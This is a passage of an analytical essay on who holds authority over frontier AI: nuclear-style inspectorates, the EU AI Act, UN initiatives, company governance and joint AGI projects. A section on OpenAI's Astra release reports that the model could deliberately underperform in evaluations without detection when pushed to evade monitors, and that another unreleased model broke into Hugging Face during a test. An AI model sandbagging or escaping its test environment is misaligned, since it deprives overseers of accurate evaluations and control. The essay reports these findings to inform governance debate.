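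Maas and Villalobos also warn against drawing lessons too readily from organisations that states founded decades ago. Governments now tend to extend existing norms and institutions instead of creating new ones, and US policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. A proposal that begins with a founding treaty is therefore harder to achieve than its historical model was.

### Could there be an IAEA for AI?

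The most popular proposal for an inspectorate is an "IAEA for AI". In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues suggested an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deployed them.

The IAEA's work depends on the fact that nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. A country under full safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find on site, and weigh and sample the material. They seal containers and leave cameras running so that on the next visit they can tell whether anyone has opened a container. They also wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared material. The agency designs its checks around quantities as small as eight kilograms of plutonium, which could be enough for one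 bomb. If material is missing, the findings go to a board of thirty-five governments, which can refer the country to the Security Council.

Specialised chips are AI's closest counterpart to plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Several favour controlling chips because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. An AI inspectorate could collect sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips, keep a register of owners and visit data centres to count the chips. A company planning a large training run would declare it, and inspectors would check whether the declared work accounted for the computing power the company had used.

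Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium that nobody is using, but seals are of little help with chips, which companies buy to run day and night. The same chips can train a dangerous model one day and forecast the weather the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips had been used for as well as where they were. Hickey, cited in Hatz's review, argues from the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles that verification is much easier when inspectors can tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might reveal enough about a training run without exposing a company's secrets.

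Other differences are harder to overcome with engineering. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than hidden uranium. Model weights have no nuclear equivalent. Someone who steals them can run the model with far fewer chips than the developer used to train it, so inspectors could account for every large data centre and still miss the theft. And while the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays much the same, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that its cost fell about tenfold every two years. An inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would add more sites to visit each time.

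The works Hatz reviewed also raise political objections. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules, and it gained its powers slowly. According to critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, the agency opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It got much stronger powers of verification in 1997, after the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who, in practice, checked only what it declared.

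Baker, whose study Hatz includes, is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance with AI agreements could become about as manageable as it has been with nuclear ones, if negotiators focus on hardware and researchers prepare the methods in advance. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on different grounds, arguing that even when a nuclear method would fail for AI, working out why is useful, and that the boldness of early nuclear proposals makes it easier to discuss ambitious proposals for AI now.

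To me the most serious difference is over who gets inspected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept only voluntary inspections. An AI inspectorate on the same terms would inspect data centres in countries such as Brazil and Norway, while the United States and China chose which of theirs to open. The inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China to be of much use.

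The history of nuclear control gives limited reason to expect governments to grant an international body strong powers. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and co-authors, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

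A more limited version might be easier to start. Stewart, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, suggests copying the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. An AI equivalent could review national regulators without access to any company's model weights.

### The European Union, where the rules bind

The EU is the working example of an international body with binding power over developers of general-purpose AI models. Its authority comes from treaties that all twenty-seven members have ratified. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely within its single market. That article is the main legal basis for the AI Act, and a separate article on personal data is the basis for some of the Act's limits on biometric surveillance.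 The European Parliament and the member governments passed the Act in 2024 under a procedure that gives no single government a veto. The Act applies directly in every member state, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

The Act gives power over general-purpose models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises it through its AI Office. Providers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

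The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the fine in court. These powers go well beyond those of an IAEA inspector, because the body that finds the problem can also order a remedy.

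The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In late 2026 the AI Office had therefore held its strongest powers for only a few months, too short to judge how it would use them against a large American company.

Political support had also weakened. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the policy institute Chatham House, describes the EU as shifting from safety towards "competitiveness" because of industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

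Member states kept some matters for themselves. The Act does not cover military or national security uses, and it generally excludes research on a model before its release. Foreign companies must comply to offer their models in Europe, but a developer that keeps a dangerous model in-house in California has no obligations to the AI Office.

The EU would be hard to copy on a global scale because a new body would lack most of what the EU had when it began to regulate AI. Its members had already pooled authority over trade for decades, and they shared a parliament, a powerful court and a market that companies were reluctant to leave.

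### What the UN has, and what leaders asked for in autumn 2026

The UN has a scientific panel and a forum on AI, but neither can give orders to developers. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the forty members of the panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over US opposition. The panel published a preliminary report in July. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) highlight the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. They write for an advocacy group that had urged the UN to create such a panel.

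The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary in September, and the next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs should by then be working towards "common understandings" on priority areas. That is a modest goal for a process that began in September 2025, but the forum lets every country take part on formally equal terms, which is rare in AI governance.

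Some governments wanted more. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would combine a standard-setter with at least part of an inspectorate, though signing the call commits a government only to exploring the idea.

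At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. A day later the list had grown to 21 countries plus the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had still not signed as of 22 September.

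Norway tried this approach in 1998, when it and Canada launched a declaration that grew into a network of eleven committed states. Maas and Villalobos credit the network with helping to bring about the Kimberley Process against the trade in conflict diamonds. A small group of states can start an initiative that larger states later join, but none of the eleven had to open its most valuable technology to inspection.

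France led a separate initiative, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The signatories that day were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI) and four civil society organisations, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list of signatories remained open. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

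Signatories of the Paris Call promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the text leaves authority with states. The Call sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. On the first day, the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed verification among the matters needing immediate results, while the Canadian version left it out of the same sentence.

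Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states at a summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

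A Secretary-General can put a subject in front of governments but cannot make them negotiate. Guterres is leaving office after a decade, so his successor will have to pursue the request for most of the year he asked for. Britain plans to seek its own agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued on 12 November, covers international AI governance.

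### Global risks and national vetoes

One argument for global authority is that a country's own regulations may not protect it from harm that crosses borders. Another is that a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate its developers lightly. Suppose the United States and China would each accept limits on AI development if the other did. Neither can safely go first, but an inspectorate that both trusted could let them act together, which even a competent national regulator could not do.

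The argument is strongest for the United States and China, the two countries least willing to take part. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute their unwillingness to self-interest. The United States gains little from letting others constrain its companies because it can regulate them at home whenever it chooses. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

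That account dates from March 2026, when the US government still preferred to shield the industry from regulation. The government has since tightened its control at home, but that doesn't mean it is willing to admit foreign inspectors.

A group of willing countries could go ahead without the others, sharing incident reports, agreeing on tests and refusing to import AI from places without adequate rules. Ho and colleagues expect such clubs to decide faster, but warn that it may be harder to enlist other countries later. A club without the United States or China could still make its members safer from some misuse, but it could do little about a model that escaped its developer's control in a non-member country.

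Negotiations are slow even when the great powers take part. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. They gave experts two years to draft a text and left open whether it would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Agreeing on a framework for all AI risks within a year therefore looks very ambitious, unless it is little more than a list of principles. Delegation can help, since a technical body could update its tests without reopening the treaty, but states would first have to agree to create that body.

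Poorer countries object most often to having an unequal voice. Guterres said that countries differ in their ability to handle AI's dangers and that those exposed to AI should have a say in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. These demands are partly about fairness, but they also concern authority, because a government that cannot test a model must rely on someone else's judgment that it is safe.

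Most countries tend to have less say in the international institutions that have more power. Kenya, for example, has an equal place in the Global Dialogue, which cannot make binding decisions, but no permanent seat on the Security Council, which can bind all UN member states. Giving every country a veto in a stronger body would be fair in one sense, but would probably produce the lowest common denominator that the Center on International Cooperation warns about. Leaving decisions to the countries with frontier developers would be quicker, but would repeat the exclusion that the body was meant to remedy. A majority vote with protections for smaller states is a plausible compromise, though the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

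Wilkinson and colleagues think that governments may refuse such terms until a disaster makes refusing too damaging. They point out that the 1986 Chernobyl accident led to international norms on nuclear safety, and that the 2007–08 financial crisis produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly and find it harder to defend a veto. An AI crisis might begin with a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system.

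The paper's examples fall short of a breakthrough to global authority. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn one another of accidents, but each kept control of its own reactors. Basel III has legal force only where national or regional authorities adopt it. These gains were useful but were mostly standards and warnings. The COVID-19 pandemic, which the paper treats as a cautionary tale, produced a disjointed response. Governments might also blame each other for an AI disaster. They might not be able to recover from it at all, in which case waiting for it would be a terrible plan.

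Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before a crisis, with agreed red lines, so that leaders have something to sign when one comes. They also want national AI safety institutes to have formal powers to respond to a crisis, and rival states to have back-channels like the Cold War "red phones". Some of this preparation needs no new treaty. For example, Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. Officials would also need shutdown procedures that work and early information about what had gone wrong, but private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

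## Why do AI companies decide so much, and by what right?

AI companies decide so much about advanced AI because they build the systems and control the computers that run them. In most countries a developer may train and release any model it likes unless a law forbids it, and few laws do. Where public authorities have not intervened, the companies have the final say by default, though no legislature gave it to them.

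AI companies remain the default decision-makers for several reasons. They own the weights of their models, which gives them a legal right to decide who may use them, and they can make binding contracts with customers. They also have expertise, and a capacity to build and run frontier models that few governments can match. OpenAI relied on each of these at a different point when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

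### How OpenAI released Astra

After tests of Astra, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for models that could cause severe harm, a model's cyber capabilities are critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

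OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke out of the browser and turned an ordinary user account into one with full control. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

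OpenAI's authority at this stage rested mostly on expertise. Few outsiders could have run such tests, and none could have run them on an unreleased model without the owner's permission. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a developer that can't always tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming has a weaker claim to know what the model can do.

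Crossing the threshold meant OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before release. It had already paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It then added monitoring that samples every token (fragment of text) a model processes. This uses roughly 20 percent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

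OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard it had written itself. Its right to set and apply that standard rested mainly on ownership, with slight support from the law. To comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI publishes a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose top tier for cyber risk uses almost the same words as the critical threshold. The document rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, which OpenAI sets.

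The authority to approve comes from a person's position in the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision.

Similarly, under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but need explicit approval from both only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

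Usage terms bind customers by contract. OpenAI relies on them for some dangers that are hard to test for in advance. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it would address manipulation by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by monitoring for violations. A customer who breaks the terms can lose access, but a voter targeted with propaganda made using the models is not a party to the contract and has no rights under it.

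OpenAI can give customers different levels of access because it hosts the model. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. Accounts it considers high-risk get a version that refuses more requests. The restrictions make sense for a model this dangerous, but they also mean that a hospital's security team may need a private company's approval to use the best tools.

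### Who can remove whom

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed this arrangement so that investors do not have full control.

Both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who choose to give up some profit, but it does much less to make them do so, because only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce it.

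Anthropic's additional safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under its 2023 design, the trustees pick their own successors and can appoint and remove a share of the company's directors that grows over time to a majority. With that majority, they can in effect replace the chief executive. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

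The Trust also has a modest role in safety decisions. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. It cannot veto an ordinary release, and the board only has to consult it before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation has appointed the corporation's directors since a restructuring in October 2025 and can remove them, even though it received only about a quarter of the shares. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the company's thresholds would allow. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out, although the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take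 them to court for neglecting the charity's purpose. When the new structure began, nearly all of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board, so largely the same people ran the business and supervised it.

OpenAI's history suggests caution about all such powers. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that then controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff.

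Some scholars see employees as a promising check on AI companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI researchers and engineers have unusual leverage because their skills are scarce and they can easily move. In 2018, for example, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Reis acknowledges signs that workers have since resisted military contracts less. And in 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat the board, whose job was to restrain the company.

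That leverage may not last either. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A walkout would do much less harm to a company with such a model.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

If owners and boards are imperfect checks, public promises might add some discipline, provided that someone tracks whether companies keep them. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the US government, starting in 2023, into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies against it, giving credit only for behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed.

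OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. A company that got zero may still have good security and prefer not to describe it, so the scores are better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies had broken them.

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. Because the review does not cover the substance of decisions, it could detect a skipped step but not a bad decision that the right people made in the right order.

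A bigger problem is that companies can change their promises. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

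Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic hasn't matched their safeguards. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

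OpenAI had moved in the same direction a year earlier. Fortune reported that under its April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Each company's reasoning is sensible enough on its own, but if every developer makes its restraint depend on everyone else's, the least careful one sets the standard, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

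Some revisions have a more innocent explanation. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July because the term had proved hard to define. Companies learn as they go, and a rule from 2023 may not suit a model from 2026. OpenAI gave much the same reason in August when it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. But a company that weakens a promise can then be rated fully compliant with it, so anyone scoring compliance also needs to record the earlier promise.

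### Are technology firms sovereign?

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the developer Inflection AI, argued that large technology firms had in effect become sovereign in the digital domains they created. They wrote that, outside China, a handful of companies controlled what AI models could do, who could use them, how and where. Only those companies understood most of what they were building, and the technology was changing too fast for legislators to keep up. They expected private businesses to largely determine AI's path for at least the next few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

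They argued that rules made without the companies would fail, so companies should attend summits and sign agreements, though without the rights of states, which represent their citizens. This has partly happened, since companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments. Suleyman had an obvious interest in the recommendation, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The forecast looked accurate for almost three years, but then much less so. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to limit a launch. China and the EU have binding powers of their own, and the supply-chain dispute showed that the Pentagon could hurt a developer without restricting its models. Sovereignty traditionally means having no lawful superior, but AI companies have several, and they also need states to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

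Bremmer and Suleyman are more convincing about knowledge. States have shown that they can stop a release, but they often depend on the developer to learn that there is a reason to stop it. In August 2026 the warning about Astra came from OpenAI's own evaluations. If its staff had run weaker tests or interpreted the results more generously, officials might have learned of the problem only after the release.

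Governments may also choose not to use the power they have. Reis draws on international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other, to explain why. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who work in that field, argue that states turn companies' networks and technologies into instruments of national power. The United States, for instance, gained more from a privately run internet that it could exploit for surveillance than it would have from regulating it jointly with other countries. A government that sees frontier AI as a strategic asset has a similar motive to leave its developers alone.

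If that is right, the companies owe much of their freedom to governments that find it useful, and governments can change their minds quickly. Calling the companies "sovereign" makes their position sound more secure than it is.

### The model and the action

Even complete control over a model may not give a company the right to decide what a customer does with it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* separates a provider's authority over a model from a deployer's authority over an action. When a bank's AI system proposes to transfer a client's money, for example, the developer knows more about what the model can do and how it tends to fail. The bank knows the client, the contract, the local rules and whose approval the transfer needs, and it will have to answer for a mistake. The paper argues that the developer should decide whether a dangerous model is fit for release, but that the bank should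 decide whether the transfer goes ahead, because a developer that decided both would have what the paper calls "authority without consequence".

The paper supports this division by comparing public frameworks in five jurisdictions. A voluntary US framework for managing AI risk and Singapore's framework for AI agents put most of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys a system, and Japan's guidance tends to do the same. Canada divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that manage their systems. The EU puts more responsibility on providers but also gives deployers duties.

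This shows that governments expect deployers to answer for what they do with AI. It is weaker evidence about whose decision should prevail when the provider and the deployer disagree. The paper also recommends a particular approval system for AI actions. One of the paper's criteria is whether controls keep working across different vendors' software, which favours systems of that kind.

Astra shows how hard the line is to draw in practice. OpenAI monitors the model while it works for customers and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a business has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

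Guarding against a misbehaving model is clearly the provider's job, but here the provider does it by blocking the deployer's action. The bank can hardly object to an emergency stop on a system that might be attacking someone else's computers. It could reasonably ask for a fast way to reverse a mistaken stop, and for a promise that OpenAI won't use the same monitor to enforce its commercial preferences. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the same boundary between provider and deployer, because the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to make of Claude.

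### Ball's competing regulators

If governments know too little and companies have too much at stake, a third party could check AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market in private regulators. A legislature would, by statute, let a government body authorise any number of private organisations. Each would set its own safety and security standards and certify developers that met them.

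Developers could choose whether to join. In return for accepting a higher standard of care, they would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misused their models to harm someone. They would still be liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

Ball prefers this to a single government regulator because he doubts that a government agency could adapt fast enough, and because he thinks nobody yet knows the best way to regulate frontier AI, so several methods should compete. He would also have the private bodies oversee whole companies, not just individual models, because companies are a more stable target. Developers now update their models almost weekly, and when they found ways to improve reasoning through post-training, many rules based on the size of the original training run failed to cover the resulting models.

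The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball would have the government audit the private bodies, renew their licences periodically and revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Developers that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose their protection from lawsuits.

These safeguards would work best against visible failures. A regulator could skimp on testing for rare catastrophes for years before anything went wrong. Officials would need considerable expertise to notice, and a shortage of expertise in government is part of the case for the scheme. Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis is a discouraging precedent. US regulators had officially recognised the leading rating agencies, but banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

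The proposal would also limit victims' ability to sue. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, if it could find him, but not the developer. Ball is betting that stricter oversight would prevent enough attacks to make up for this. That depends on companies joining, and they will join only if they fear lawsuits more than they dislike oversight. The July FRONTIER Act avoids that problem because it would require the largest developers to use its verifiers.

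### Conflicts of interest and consent

Companies currently judge the danger of products they want to sell. The Dukakis Institute, a Boston policy organisation, says of the Astra decision that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders cannot say how it compares with another developer's threshold. The institute makes this complaint even though it thinks OpenAI was unusually open, even about facts that hurt its own case. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

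Conflicts of interest can also affect who judges a company's products. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, employees who assess their company's products know that management normally decides how their teams are organised.

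OpenAI can point out that it slowed down in response to its tests, delaying its most important product and accepting a large continuing cost for monitoring. That is real evidence of good faith, but a single case under intense public attention shows little about what a company would do if it were short of money or falling behind. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors under the agreements it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

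Anthropic largely accepts the objection, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. It defends continuing development until then, arguing that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. This defence is less convincing because any developer can use it after deciding for itself that its rivals are less careful.

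Independent judges would not resolve the objection from consent, because even a company that assessed every risk correctly would be imposing those risks on people who never agreed to them. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) raises this problem through a close reading of two 2024 essays, one by Sam Altman and one by Dario Amodei. In Barkett's view, both essays present AGI as inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable. The companies' authority comes from technical capacity and capital, and they have no formal democratic accountability for the future they describe. The essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries, but those people had no part in deciding what would benefit them.

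Two essays are a small sample, and a close reading can't show whether they persuaded anyone. But the point about accountability doesn't depend on the essays.

The companies' usual answer is that they serve everyone. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it wants to make the benefits widely accessible. But people can benefit from a decision without having a say in it. Customers have a limited say, because they accept the terms of service and can take their money elsewhere. An engineer at a water plant who has to deal with an attack by somebody else's AI system can do neither.

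Legislation is the most direct remedy, since a company that follows democratically made rules can claim some of the legislature's authority for what it does. But this helps only the people the legislature represents, and most people affected by a frontier model live in other countries. Their governments might be able to gain a say by buying shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed opening ownership of AGI developers to investors and governments around the world.

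## Could a jointly owned company or project develop AGI for many countries?

Under the joint project model, a country's right to decide comes from ownership, so it applies even when the developer is abroad. Kenya cannot license an AI developer in San Francisco, for example, but if it owned part of the company, it could vote on who runs it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no frontier AGI project run by an international organisation or openly run by a national government. Designers have therefore borrowed from older institutions. A state project would follow the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States. A shared research body would follow CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A consortium would follow Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Bostrom's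 own proposal, open global investment, would use an ordinary company and let people, funds and governments around the world buy its shares.

### The bomb project and the physics laboratory

In a project modelled on the Manhattan Project, one government owns the project and officials run it by giving orders. This model is mainly a baseline that joint projects would have to improve on. The government can vet the staff, classify the work and stop it at will. But keeping the work secret from spies also hides it from legislators. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

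*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests some internal checks. Auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Staff would also prepare for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These checks could help a well-meaning government avoid mistakes, but they would do much less to stop a government that wanted to misuse the system, because the auditors would work for it.

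Allies also have reason to be wary. Britain and Canada worked on the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war. As Bostrom recounts in a later version of his paper, the US Congress then passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut the allies off from the technology. Britain had to recreate it at great expense.

CERN is a fully joint project, funded by its member states, each of which has one vote on its council. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. An AGI project could adopt the same voting system, but it could hardly be as open. Bostrom asks how a project with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection, could stop anyone from stealing a model before it was safe to release.

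Money is another difficulty. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) reports that CERN wants to build a $19 billion collider and that its funding was still unsettled in May 2026. By comparison, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that the largest AI training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A joint project still has supporters in Europe. *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026) treats founding a European CERN for AI as a constitutional act, because it would mean settling who owns and governs what.

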